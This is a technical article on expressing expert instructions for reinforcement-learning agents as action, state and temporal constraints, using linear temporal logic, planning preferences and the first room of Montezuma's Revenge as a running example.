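# Expert instructions as action, state and temporal constraints on agent trajectories

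## Trajectories, rewards and temporal logic

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. People who know a task well often want to tell an agent how to do it in ordinary sentences, such as "go down the ladder, then walk right, and do not fall". Such an instruction works as a test that some courses of behaviour pass and others fail. Researchers have two main ways of giving this test to a machine. One is to write the instruction in a formal language, so that a program can check behaviour against it. This is usually linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for when statements must be true along a sequence. The other is to convert the instruction into rewards, which are numbers that an agent learns to collect by trial and error. This way of learning is called reinforcement learning. Both methods need a precise definition of a "course of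 behaviour", which can be given using a single room in an old video game.

### The room

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a platform game for the Atari 2600 console. The player steers an explorer, Joe, who starts near the top of the first room between two locked doors. The key hangs a long way below him. Sukai Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, took instructions for the room from players' forums. Slightly shortened, they run:

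1. Go down the ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt.
2. Jump to the rope, then to the platform on the right.
3. Go down the next ladder, wait for the rolling skull and jump over it.
4. Climb the ladder at the left end and jump to take the key.
5. Return to the starting point and leave by the door on the left.

Joe loses a life if he touches the skull or falls too far. The game itself gives points for only two things in this room. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu et al., 2019), which describes a method for discovering the hidden order of subgoals in such tasks, reports 100 points for the key and another 300 for opening a door.

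### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of the situation at one step. In DeepSynth, it is a stack of the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, because a single image would not show which way the skull is rolling. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) instead located the objects on the screen, which produced more than 700,000 distinct states for one room.

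An action is something the agent can do at a step, in this case a joystick input. The game simulator offers 18 actions, but Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening found that only six change anything in this room. A transition is the move from one state to the next after an action. It can be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, or involve chance. In their version of the game, the chosen action is carried out 90% of the time and a random one replaces it otherwise. States, actions and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

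A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy. A policy is acceptable if the expert would accept the behaviour it produces.

If neither the game nor the policy involves chance, a policy produces exactly one trajectory from the game's start, so judging the trajectory is enough to judge the policy. Sukai Huang and colleagues make this assumption in their theory. They call the correspondence between policies and trajectories one-to-one, which is slightly too strong, since two policies that differ only in states Joe never reaches give the same trajectory. If chance is involved, a policy can produce many different trajectories, and it is natural to judge it by the probability that its trajectory passes the test.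 How high that probability must be is a separate choice. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening count a policy as satisfying a requirement if the probability is above zero, which is a very low bar, although their algorithm then tries to maximize the probability.

### Rewards and discounting

A reward function assigns a number to each step, typically on the basis of the state and the action. The agent tries to maximise the total, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

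r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Sukai Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose Joe takes the key at step 200 and opens the door at step 400. The discounted total is 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 18.8. If he does the same things at half the pace, taking the key at step 400 and opening the door at step 800, the total drops to about 1.9. Discounting is mathematically useful because it keeps the total finite over an endless run. A reward of 1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity, and with γ at 0.99 it adds up to 100. But discounting also makes the faster run score ten times as much as the slower one, although the forum players expressed no view about speed.

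A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. The first room is a standard example, because Joe has to get through four of the five instructions before he receives any reward. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, which had matched human players on a number of other Atari games, scored 0 here after 200 million frames of training. Its random exploration never reached the key, so it had no reward to learn from. Agents can now get through the room with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The baseline agent of Sukai Huang and colleagues, which receives such a bonus, found the way out in every run.

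### Markov rewards

A reward is Markov when it depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, so what Joe did earlier makes no difference.

Whether a reward is Markov depends on how much the state records. If the state were only Joe's position, a reward for reaching the door *with the key* would not be Markov, because the same position at the door should earn 300 points on one trajectory and nothing on another. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of going to a target and coming back. Halfway along the path, the agent is in the same state on the way out as on the way back, and a reward on states and actions does not track which leg the agent is on. In the actual game, the key disappears from its place once Joe takes it, so the screen shows whether he has taken it.

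The current screen does not always show whether the agent followed an instruction. The first forum instruction is to go down the ladder, and agents without guidance tend not to do so. The DeepSynth agent skipped the middle ladder and jumped straight for the rope, and Sukai Huang and colleagues saw their baseline agent jump off the cliff instead of climbing down. A little later, the screen looks the same whether Joe took the ladder or jumped. So if the expert wants to give a reward at the door only for runs that used the ladder, the reward has to depend on history. A non-Markov reward can do this because it is a function of the whole trajectory so far. The alternative is to add memory to the state, usually with an automaton, a small machine that records progress.

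### From steps to events

Forum players talk about ladders, keys and doors rather than pixels. Propositions and a labelling function connect the two vocabularies. A proposition is a named statement that is true or false at each step, such as "Joe is on the rope". The labelling function is a detector that takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it, which can be empty.

DeepSynth uses a simple labelling function. Software first picks out the objects on the screen: the character Joe, three ladders, the rope, the key and the door. If Joe's pixels overlap the rope's in any of the state's four stacked images, the state is labelled {rope}. As Joe moves, the labels form a sequence, and a formula can refer only to this sequence.

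The choice of propositions limits what an instruction can mention. DeepSynth's list doesn't include the skull, the conveyor belt or falling, so it can't express "do not fall". *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) describes the same room by different events, in which Joe reaches the key, reaches the door with the key, collides with the skull, or falls. Either of the last two ends the attempt in failure. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening left falling out of DeepSynth's list on purpose because Joe survives short drops but dies from long ones, and they did not think they could assume a rule for this in advance. Their agent keeps losing lives by falling until it learns that such moves don't help it progress.

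One more simplification makes the sequences short enough to read. Going down a ladder takes many steps, with Joe at the top, then in the middle, then at the bottom, and "down" as the action each time. Sukai Huang and colleagues treat the whole stretch as one unit. Such a unit is an event: a stretch of trajectory that one simple sentence describes. A run of several hundred steps can then become a sequence of five events:

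| Position | Event | True proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Joe goes down the ladder | ladder |
| 1 | Joe walks right on the belt | belt |
| 2 | Joe takes the key | key |
| 3 | Joe is back where he started | start |
| 4 | Joe goes through the door | door |

The rope and the skull no longer appear because no proposition in this list covers them. A sixth proposition, fall, is false throughout. The logic takes a detector's output as given, and how reliably the detector recognises such events in real play is a separate problem.

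### The syntax and semantics of LTL

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 as a language for reasoning about computer programs. Every proposition is an LTL formula, and so is the constant *true*. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), ○φ (next) and φ U ψ (until).

The semantics gives each formula a truth value at each position i of a sequence:

- A proposition is true at i when it is in the label at i.
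- ¬φ is true at i when φ is false at i.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at i when both φ and ψ are.
- ○φ is true at i when φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i when ψ is true at some position j, either i itself or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trajectory satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0.

The clause for "until" requires ψ to hold at some point, which the English word does not always imply. It is also easy to swap the clause's two sides. De Giacomo and Vardi do so in their informal explanation in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, although their formal definition has the correct order.

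The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" and "if … then" (written →) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for *true* U φ. Since *true* holds everywhere, this only requires that φ hold now or later. "Always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ, meaning that there is no position, now or later, at which φ fails.

### Three formulas by hand

The way to evaluate a formula is from the inside out, one row per subformula. For the five events above (T for true, F for false):

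| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True proposition | ladder | belt | key | start | door |
| ◇door | T | T | T | T | T |
| key ∧ ◇door | F | F | T | F | F |
| **◇(key ∧ ◇door)** | T | T | T | F | F |
| ¬door | T | T | T | T | F |
| **¬door U key** | T | T | T | F | F |
| ladder ∧ belt | F | F | F | F | F |
| **◇(ladder ∧ belt)** | F | F | F | F | F |

The first formula in bold means "take the key and, from then on, eventually go through the door". Joe takes the key at position 2 and the door still lies ahead, so the part in brackets is true there. Position 2 is in the future of position 0, so the whole formula is true at position 0. The formula is false by position 3, since no key lies ahead, but the trajectory still satisfies it because only the value at position 0 counts.

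The first formula would still be true if Joe went through a door, came back for the key and went through the door again. The second formula rules this out by requiring that Joe not go through a door until he gets the key. It is true at position 0 because Joe gets the key at position 2 and does not go through a door at position 0 or 1.

The third formula is false everywhere. Sukai Huang and colleagues use this pattern to translate "go down that ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt", with □¬p attached, where p stands for falling off the belt. But ladder ∧ belt requires both events at the same position, and Joe does one after the other, so the formula is false of a trajectory that does exactly what the sentence describes. Letting each proposition stay true once its event has happened would fix this, but the formula would then accept the events in either order, and their discussion of the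 sentence puts the ladder first. The formula for that order is ◇(ladder ∧ ◇belt), which is true of Joe's trajectory. If the expert had told Joe to go down the ladder *after* walking right, the translation would be ◇(belt ∧ ◇ladder), which is false of his trajectory.

Real specifications join several such pieces with "and". For this room Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening wrote

◇(key ∧ ◇door) ∧ □(door → □door) ∧ □(skull → □skull)

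where skull means that Joe has run into the skull. The last part looks odd, since it reads "once at the skull, always at the skull" where one would expect □¬skull, "never at the skull". It amounts to the same thing in the end. The first part requires Joe to reach the door, and the second requires him to stay there. If he had also hit the skull at any time, he would have to be at both places for ever after, which is impossible.

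### Infinite and finite sequences

Pnueli's logic is about sequences that never end. This suits an operating system, which should run indefinitely, but Sukai Huang and colleagues cut off each of Joe's attempts after 1,200 frames. De Giacomo and Vardi set out the version of LTL for finite sequences, often written LTLf. The grammar is the same, but "eventually" and "always" range only over the positions up to the last one. The clause for "next" gains a condition: ○φ is true at i when position i + 1 exists and φ is true there.

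At the last position, then, ○φ is false whatever φ is. Even ○*true* is false, and this gives a neat way of marking the end, since ¬○*true* holds at the last position and nowhere else. People who find this too harsh can use a "weak next", which is true whenever no next position exists. There is a third convention too. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, study the common practice of repeating the last state for ever and then applying ordinary LTL. The conventions give different answers at position 4, where Joe has just gone through the door:

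| Convention | ○door at position 4 | ○key at position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sequence, ordinary next | false | false |
| Finite sequence, weak next | true | true |
| Last state repeated for ever | true | false |
| Play really continues | depends on the next event | depends on the next event |

Some familiar equivalences also fail on finite sequences. In ordinary LTL, ¬○key and ○¬key always have the same value. At the end of a finite sequence, the first is true because there is no next position with a key, and the second is false because there is no next position. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics which equivalences still hold, including this one. About a fifth of the answers were wrong.

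Combinations of "always" and "eventually" change meaning more drastically between infinite and finite sequences. On an infinite sequence, □◇start means that Joe keeps returning to his starting point forever, so it can express an order to patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite sequence it means only that Joe is at the starting point at the last position. ◇□start means on an infinite sequence that he eventually stays there for good, but on a finite sequence it means the same as □◇start. Conditional forms keep more of their meaning. For example, □(key → ◇door), "whenever Joe takes the key, he goes through the door then or later", is a sensible requirement on either kind of sequence.

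Authors do not always say which kind they mean. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, found two earlier papers on training neural networks with temporal logic that left this unclear. In one of them, the code did not match the mathematics, which Chevallier and colleagues attribute partly to this ambiguity. Notation is not a reliable guide either. Greenman and colleagues write X for the ordinary next, while Chevallier and colleagues write X for the weak next and U for a weak "until" that does not require its second part ever to happen.

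The choice between finite and infinite sequences also affects when a formula can be judged true or false during an agent's training. A single fall permanently violates □¬fall on either kind of sequence. On an infinite sequence, ◇door can't be proved false however long Joe wanders about the room, because he might still go through the door later. On a finite sequence, it is false if he has not gone through the door by the last frame.

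## The case for writing instructions as constraints

An agent that jumps off the cliff in the first room can still fetch the key and leave by the door, so it scores as many points as an agent that climbs down the ladder. The forum players told the agent to take the ladder. Distinguishing the two runs requires a test of the whole trajectory, and proponents of constraints want to specify that test directly.

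### The three constraints

Sukai Huang and colleagues define a test of this kind for games and policies that involve no chance. They write Π for the set of all policies and pick out two smaller sets inside it:

- Π_G contains every policy whose trajectory ends in a goal state, for example with Joe through the door. They call these policies acceptable.
- Π_INST contains the acceptable policies that the expert's instruction favours, so Π_INST ⊆ Π_G.

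The jumping agent is in Π_G but not in Π_INST. Treating Π_INST as a subset of Π_G also assumes that every agent that follows the instruction reaches the goal. That is reasonable for the five forum instructions together, but not for the first one alone, since Joe could go down the ladder, walk right and then stand still until time runs out.

An instruction is then a combination of three constraints. With τ^π for the trajectory that policy π produces, A for the set of actions and S for the set of states, they are:

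- the action constraint, C_a = {a ∈ A : a occurs in τ^π for some π ∈ Π_INST}
- the state constraint, C_s = {s ∈ S : s occurs in τ^π for some π ∈ Π_INST}
- the temporal constraint, C_t, which covers how the steps of a trajectory follow one another. It has no set formula. Sukai Huang and colleagues suggest a formal language such as LTL.

A trajectory follows the instruction if and only if it satisfies all three constraints. If it satisfies only some of them, it is partially matched.

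This approach is somewhat circular, because the constraints are supposed to determine which trajectories follow the instruction, but working out C_a or C_s requires already knowing Π_INST. In practice, somebody has to supply the preferred trajectories by hand, as the researchers did sentence by sentence for their simulated experiments.

### All of the actions, or only those actions?

C_a is defined as a set of actions, but the definition doesn't specify how a trajectory satisfies it. If A(τ) is the set of actions in trajectory τ, the constraint could mean that τ uses only actions in C_a, so A(τ) ⊆ C_a, or that τ uses all of them, so C_a ⊆ A(τ).

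Suppose the expert is happy with two ways of going down the ladder and walking right. In one, Joe presses down, down, right. In the other he pauses at the bottom: down, down, wait, right. C_a is then {down, wait, right}, and the two readings give these verdicts:

| Run | "Only" | "All" |
|---|---|---|
| down, down, right (preferred) | pass | fail |
| down, down, wait, right (preferred) | pass | pass |
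| right (Joe walks off the edge) | pass | fail |
| down, down, wait, right, jump | fail | pass |

The "all" reading rejects one of the two trajectories the set came from. This happens whenever the preferred trajectories don't all use exactly the same actions. The "only" reading never rejects a preferred trajectory, but it also accepts Joe walking off the edge and would accept him doing nothing. Over the whole room it excludes even less, because the five instructions together have Joe moving in all four directions, jumping and waiting.

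The same problem is worse for states. If a state is a stack of screen images, it includes the skull's position, so two good runs will rarely show the same sequence of screens. An "all" constraint would then require Joe to pass through every screen of every preferred run. An "only" constraint would be violated as soon as the skull was somewhere it hadn't been in those runs. These constraints become usable once they refer to propositions such as "Joe is on the ladder" instead of raw states.

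Separate sets also don't record which action went with which state. Sukai Huang and colleagues point out that "cut down the tree" contains both an action, cutting down, and an object, the tree. An agent could touch the tree and cut down something else. Likewise, Joe could satisfy both sets by climbing *up* the ladder and pressing "down" somewhere on the belt.

The same paper later treats each constraint as the set of policies that satisfy it, so the policies that follow the instruction are those in Π_Ca ∩ Π_Cs ∩ Π_Ct. This definition is a better starting point than the sets of actions and states because it works with any condition that someone states, including one about an action in a particular place.

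### What the match between policies and trajectories leaves out

The theory also relies on the claim that policies and trajectories correspond one to one, except when policies differ only in states the agent never visits. This exception is common. In a toy game with 10 states in which the agent must act and 8 actions, a trajectory through 4 of those states leaves the policy's choice in the other 6 free, so 8⁶ = 262,144 policies produce it. Only 8⁴ = 4,096 policies produce a trajectory through 6 states.

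This doesn't affect the pass-or-fail test, since policies with the same trajectory get the same result, but it does affect counting. Sukai Huang and colleagues speculate that rewards based on an instruction will help an agent when Π_INST is about as large as Π_G. If we count policies, a single shortcut through 4 states counts 64 times as much as a single proper route through 6, although each is one way of playing. Counting trajectories would avoid this.

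A second consequence is that no trajectory that reaches the goal visits a state twice, if the policy always takes the same action in a given state and the environment is deterministic. An agent that returned to an earlier state would repeat what it did there and loop forever. Joe can obey "return to the starting point" only because the key has gone from the screen, so the starting point is now a different state.

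In their experiments, the game has a 25% probability of repeating the previous joystick input instead of using the one the agent chose. Whether the agent follows an instruction therefore has to be expressed as a probability.

### Repairing the ladder formula

The worked example of a temporal constraint is the order to go down the ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt without falling off it. Sukai Huang and colleagues write it as

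◇(p₁ ∧ p₂) ∧ □¬p₃

where p₁ is going down the ladder, p₂ is walking right on the belt and p₃ is falling off. Joe's five-event run failed this pattern in the previous section, because the formula asks for both events at the same position. With one event per position every other run fails it too, so the formula, used as a test, would leave Π_INST empty.

The repair depends on what the expert meant. If the order of the two events doesn't matter, each needs its own "eventually":

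◇p₁ ∧ ◇p₂ ∧ □¬p₃

If the ladder has to come first, the second "eventually" goes inside the first, so that the search for the belt starts from the position where Joe took the ladder:

◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂) ∧ □¬p₃

This still lets Joe walk on the belt beforehand, as long as he does it again afterwards. To forbid the belt until he has used the ladder takes an "until":

(¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ □¬p₃

This last formula requires Joe to take the ladder at some point but doesn't require him to walk on the belt. If the expert wants both, it needs ◇p₂ as well. If the expert only means "no belt before the ladder" and doesn't mind Joe doing neither, the first part becomes (¬p₂ U p₁) ∨ □¬p₂. Short runs show the differences:

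| Events | Original | Any order | In this order | ¬p₂ U p₁ | Neither required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladder, belt | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| belt, ladder | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| belt, ladder, belt | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| ladder, rope | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| rope | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| ladder, fall, belt | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

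Sukai Huang and colleagues say that the sentence favours trajectories with the ladder event first and the belt event later, with any number of other events in between. The run "belt, ladder, belt", in which Joe would jump down to the belt, climb back up and then come down properly, satisfies this "in this order" formula. The expert would have to decide whether it should.

The nested pattern can also fail when an instruction repeats an action. In the second forum instruction, Joe jumps to the rope and then jumps again to the platform. If one proposition represents both jumps, a single jump satisfies ◇(jump ∧ ◇jump), because "eventually" includes the present position. The formula ◇(jump ∧ ○◇jump) requires a second jump at a later position.

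With these patterns a condensed version of the whole room fits on a line:

◇(ladder ∧ ◇(belt ∧ ◇(rope ∧ ◇(key ∧ ◇door)))) ∧ □¬fall ∧ □¬skull

### Initial, goal, action and state constraints

A different division comes from research on planning, where a program is told what each action does and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Cassie Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a benchmark that adds one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. The extra sentence makes the problems much harder for language models. One setting is BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table.

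They sort the sentences by what changes once the sentence is in force, leaving aside any bookkeeping facts that were added to express it:

- An initial constraint changes the starting state.
- A goal constraint changes the set of goal states.
- An action constraint shrinks the set of valid action sequences.
- A state constraint shrinks the set of valid state sequences and belongs to none of the other categories.

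The running example has a red block on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to reverse the red and blue blocks. Without a constraint, this takes four actions: unstack red, put it down, pick up blue, stack it on red. An initial constraint that all three blocks start on the table cuts the plan to the last two actions. A goal constraint that all three blocks end on the table cuts it to the first two. An action constraint requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow one immediately afterwards, which lengthens the plan to six actions. A state constraint bans stacks of more than one block once the robot has started, so no plan exists.

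The initial and goal categories don't fit the idea of picking out a subset of acceptable behaviour. In the original problem, the red block was on top of the blue one, so a plan couldn't start by picking up blue. An instruction that puts red on the table at the start makes that plan valid, which replaces the task. Cassie Huang and colleagues ran into this when they used LTL, where they describe the world, the start, the goal and the constraint in separate formulas and join them with "and". Adding a formula this way can only narrow what is allowed. "Red is on the table" contradicts "red is on blue", and they left initial constraints out of their LTL tests.

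The line between action and state constraints is harder to defend. In BlocksWorld, the starting state and the actions determine every later state. Any sentence that rules out a sequence of states therefore also rules out the action sequences that lead to it, so the sentence is an action constraint. Since the state category includes only constraints that fit no other category, it is empty. Even the ban on stacks is an action constraint, because it leaves no valid action sequences.

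An appendix gives a version without this problem. It drops the action category and aims to prove that state, initial and goal constraints cover everything. The proof compares the valid state sequences before and after the sentence is added. If the new set is strictly smaller, the sentence is a state constraint. If it contains sequences that weren't valid before, the start or the goal must have changed. If the two sets are equal, then according to the proof the sentence restricts nothing and so isn't a constraint.

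That last step is wrong for instructions about *how* to do something. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) describes a travel problem in which walking and taking the bus have the same recorded effect, which is that the traveller is now at the next place. Taking the bus requires having money but doesn't use any up. Telling someone with money to walk and not take the bus therefore rules out many plans but no state sequences. So the action category is still useful, at least where two actions can have the same result.

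### Actions and states in one notation

None of these four categories covers time, although several of the sample sentences depend on it. The sentence about the red and yellow blocks counts as an action constraint, even though "immediately after" is a condition on order. "You must visit the corridor before the pantry", from a setting in which an agent searches a house for a coin, also counts as an action constraint, though it mentions only places and their order. Cassie Huang and colleagues give the LTL pattern ¬pantry U corridor for such sentences, which has the same form as the ladder formula with "until".

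The overlap stops being a problem if one formula can mention both states and actions. Son and Pontelli do this with an expression occ(a), which is true at a step when the next action is a. In the terms of the previous section, the label at position i contains the propositions true in state sᵢ and also the name of the action aᵢ. Everything so far then fits in LTL:

| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
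| Use both "down" and "right" | ◇down ∧ ◇right |
| Never jump | □¬jump |
| Pass through the ladder and the belt | ◇on_ladder ∧ ◇on_belt |
| Press "down" while on the ladder | ◇(on_ladder ∧ down) |
| Ladder first, belt later | ◇(ladder ∧ ◇belt) |
| Move yellow immediately after red | □(set_down_red → ○lift_yellow) |
| No stacks once the robot has started | ○□¬stacked |

The two readings of C_a are now written differently. "All" means "eventually" for every action in the set, and "only" means "always not" for every action outside it. The fourth row expresses the pairing of an action with a state, which separate sets can't do.

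Cassie Huang and colleagues explain the sentence about the blocks with a single action, move(red), which move(yellow) must follow at the next step. But the robot has no single action for moving a block; it lifts the block and then sets it down. If each of those actions counted as a move, the robot would break the rule just by setting red down after lifting it. The formula therefore has to link the end of one move to the start of the next. In the formula for the stacks, ○ stands for "once you start", since red is already on blue at position 0.

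Whether a condition is about actions or states depends partly on what the state records. To express "go to this room right after picking up the coin" with state propositions alone, Cassie Huang and colleagues write the pickup as a change from not having the coin to having it, ¬has_coin ∧ ○has_coin. This works because there is only one way to get the coin. It would not work for distinguishing walking from taking the bus, since both can produce the same change, unless the state also recorded the last action.

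### Hard constraints and preferences

The 2023 definitions by Sukai Huang and colleagues make nearly the same division that Son and Pontelli made in 2005. Son and Pontelli distinguish preferences about states, actions and whole trajectories, and add rankings for combining several preferences. Their formulas use the temporal operators next, always, until and eventually over finite trajectories.

A planning problem can have too many solutions. A trip in three legs, with ten ways of covering each leg, has 1,000 possible plans, one of which is to walk the whole way. Walking may be the only sensible plan for visiting a neighbour, but most people would reject it for a long trip. A goal such as "be at the airport" doesn't specify which plan the traveller would prefer.

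Small differences in wording matter here too. A traveller who doesn't want to call a taxi can write always(¬occ(call_taxi(home))), while one who doesn't want to see a taxi near the house can write always(¬available_taxi(home)). A taxi already waiting outside violates the second constraint but not the first.

Son and Pontelli argue that such wishes should usually be soft. Someone who prefers a taxi to driving will still drive to the airport when there are no taxis, but if "take a taxi" were a hard constraint, the planner would report that no plan exists. This is a serious problem with treating every instruction as a strict test, because an expert who says "take a taxi" probably doesn't want the agent to miss the flight if it can't find one. A strict test also can't show which failures are worse, since running into the skull and using the wrong ladder both put a trajectory outside Π_INST.

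Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, extended this work in a language called LPP, which lets a user say how much worse one option is than another. Their example is Claire, who wants to end the evening at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order in or go to a restaurant. The basic formulas are pass-or-fail conditions on a trajectory, and they can mix actions and states, as in "never drive while it is snowing". Each option then gets a value from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). If Claire is tired, she might choose:

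| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Order in | 0 |
| Cook without leaving home | 0.2 |
| Eat at a restaurant | 0.7 |
| Cook after going out | 0.9 |

A plan gets the value of the first option it satisfies. Cooking crêpes from what is in the kitchen scores 0.2, and driving to the shop for spaghetti and then cooking it scores 0.9. If she also has a preference about what to eat, she can ask for both preferences or for either one. The plan gets the worse of the two values if she asks for both, and the better one if she asks for either.

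Hard constraints can still be used alongside preferences. If Claire refuses to go out at all, always(at(home)) removes every plan in which she leaves the house, and the preferences rank the remaining plans. This combination seems to me the more natural way to read most spoken instructions. "Do not fall" would be a hard constraint, and "take the ladder" perhaps a strong preference.

Bienvenu and colleagues also analyzed the computational complexity. Checking whether a given plan satisfies one of the basic formulas takes time polynomial in the size of the input. Finding a plan that does so is harder, partly because the plan may need to visit a state twice, which never helps when only the final state matters. But for problems with a finite list of true-or-false facts, deciding whether such a plan exists is still in PSPACE, the complexity class that already contains ordinary planning of this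 kind.

The planning community had meanwhile put similar ideas into its standard language, PDDL. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes the version for that year's international planning competition. It has strong constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, and soft constraints, which a plan can violate for a penalty. Users can attach strong constraints to the domain description, which suits safety rules and legal requirements that apply to every task.

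PDDL3 offers ready-made patterns instead of arbitrary LTL. One of them, sometime-before, takes two conditions and requires that whenever the first is true, the second was true at some earlier point. If the first condition is having the belt and the second is having the ladder, the pattern gives the version of "not the belt before the ladder" that doesn't require getting either one. Gerevini and Long chose to allow only conditions on states, though they acknowledged that conditions on actions would be valuable. Conditions on actions are the main thing LPP can express and PDDL3 can't, but PDDL3 can express deadlines, such as reaching a place within ten steps.

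A plan's penalty is the sum of the weights of the preferences it violates. In one example, three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third has a penalty of 11, and one that violates the second and third has a penalty of 6, so the second plan is better. The user has to be careful about what counts as one violation. If "every tourist visits Paris" is a single preference, the penalty is the same whether one tourist misses Paris or fifty do. If each tourist has a separate preference, the penalty is fifty times as large in the second case. Weighted preferences like these are close to a reward function, but one whose terms a person can still read.

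### The arguments for writing constraints

Constraints are appealing partly because they are easy to read. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that designing a reward mixes the job of saying what the agent should accomplish with the job of giving it hints that help it learn. For a warehouse robot that moves boxes, the designer has to decide when to reward the robot, how to weigh a collision against a delivery, and how often to give feedback. The specification "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" requires none of these decisions. Somebody still has to make the robot learn, but they can change the hints without changing what counts as success.

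Constraints can also be combined like sentences. If the expert adds "and stay away from the skull", the formula gains □¬skull and the rest doesn't change, whereas adding a penalty to a sum of rewards can change the balance among all the old terms. When an agent fails, we can also check which part of the formula it violated. Sukai Huang and colleagues similarly end by proposing to replace the single number that a language-based reward produces with separate signals for the different types of constraint.

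The most developed argument is that a formula can survive a change of environment when a reward doesn't. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a task description to a program that should work on every input, where the input is the environment and the output is a policy. They illustrate the problem with a single choice. The agent wants to reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as bumping into a table:

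- Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- Action a₂ takes it safely to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p it slips into a different bad state and stays there forever.

The first action never succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is right for any p below 1. Now try to get this from a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Counting from the starting state, the values are:

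- a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r
- a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The agent prefers a₂ when r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p, where r is the penalty and p is the slip probability. The 4 is the sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which is the multiple of the penalty that an endless stay in a bad state adds up to. With a slip probability of 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent prefer a₂. At 0.19, the penalty has to exceed 3.04. From 0.2 upwards no penalty is enough, and at 0.3, the value Littman and colleagues use in their example, raising the penalty makes a₂ less attractive. This happens because the reward adds up expected time in bad states, so a 30% risk of being stuck forever counts for more than one certain visit. The formula ¬bad U goal instead requires the agent to reach the goal without entering a bad state at all. It favours a₂ at every slip probability, and nobody has to know what that probability is.

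Littman and colleagues go too far in concluding that no reward function gives the right incentives at 0.3. If the designer sets a penalty of 1 for the bad state on a₁'s path and none for the one on a₂'s, a₁ has a value of −0.16 and a₂ has a value of 0.64(1 − p), so the agent chooses correctly for every p below 1. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 would also work at 0.3, with a penalty above 0.375. But the first change requires knowing which bad state lies on which path, and the second requires a rough idea of how slippery the floor is. The designer therefore still has to adjust the reward to the environment, which they wanted to avoid. Littman and colleagues' own solution is to add one bit of memory that records whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so that it is penalized only once. They accept rewards as a means of controlling an agent, but they want people to write the task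 in logic and have the rewards derived from it.

A formula does not transfer to every environment. The one above still applies if the probabilities change, but it needs a detector that can recognize bad states in the new environment. An instruction such as "go down the ladder" does not apply in a room without a ladder. A general instruction such as "do not fall" would carry over to other rooms much more easily than the forum players' route to the key.

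Plain LTL can also be too strict for an agent that has to learn from experience. Littman and colleagues consider □good, "stay in the good state forever", with two actions that each keep the agent there with some probability at each step. If that probability is exactly 1 for the first action and 0.9999 for the second, the first satisfies the formula with certainty and the second satisfies it with probability zero, because over an endless run the agent will eventually leave the good state. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish a probability of 1 from every value just below it.

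Geometric LTL solves this by giving each temporal operator a small chance of expiring at every step, much as discounting shrinks later rewards. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring per step, the second action satisfies it with a probability of about 0.999, so confusing the two actions hardly matters. A fixed time limit has a similar effect. In plain LTL with a limit of 1,200 steps, an agent using the second action has about an 89% chance of never leaving the good state.

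## The case for learning a reward from the instruction

To use any formula in the previous section, someone must first choose its propositions and build a detector for each one. Researchers who favour learned rewards want to skip this work. They train a model on examples of behaviour and language, give it the expert's sentence unchanged, and use the model's score to guide the agent.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) point out in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people with no training can write "Jump over the skull while going to the left", but designing intermediate rewards for the same behaviour is hard. A learned model can also take raw images as input, so nobody has to locate the skull first. Its score can rise gradually as the agent gets closer to what the sentence describes, whereas under ◇door Joe gets no credit for getting halfway to the door.

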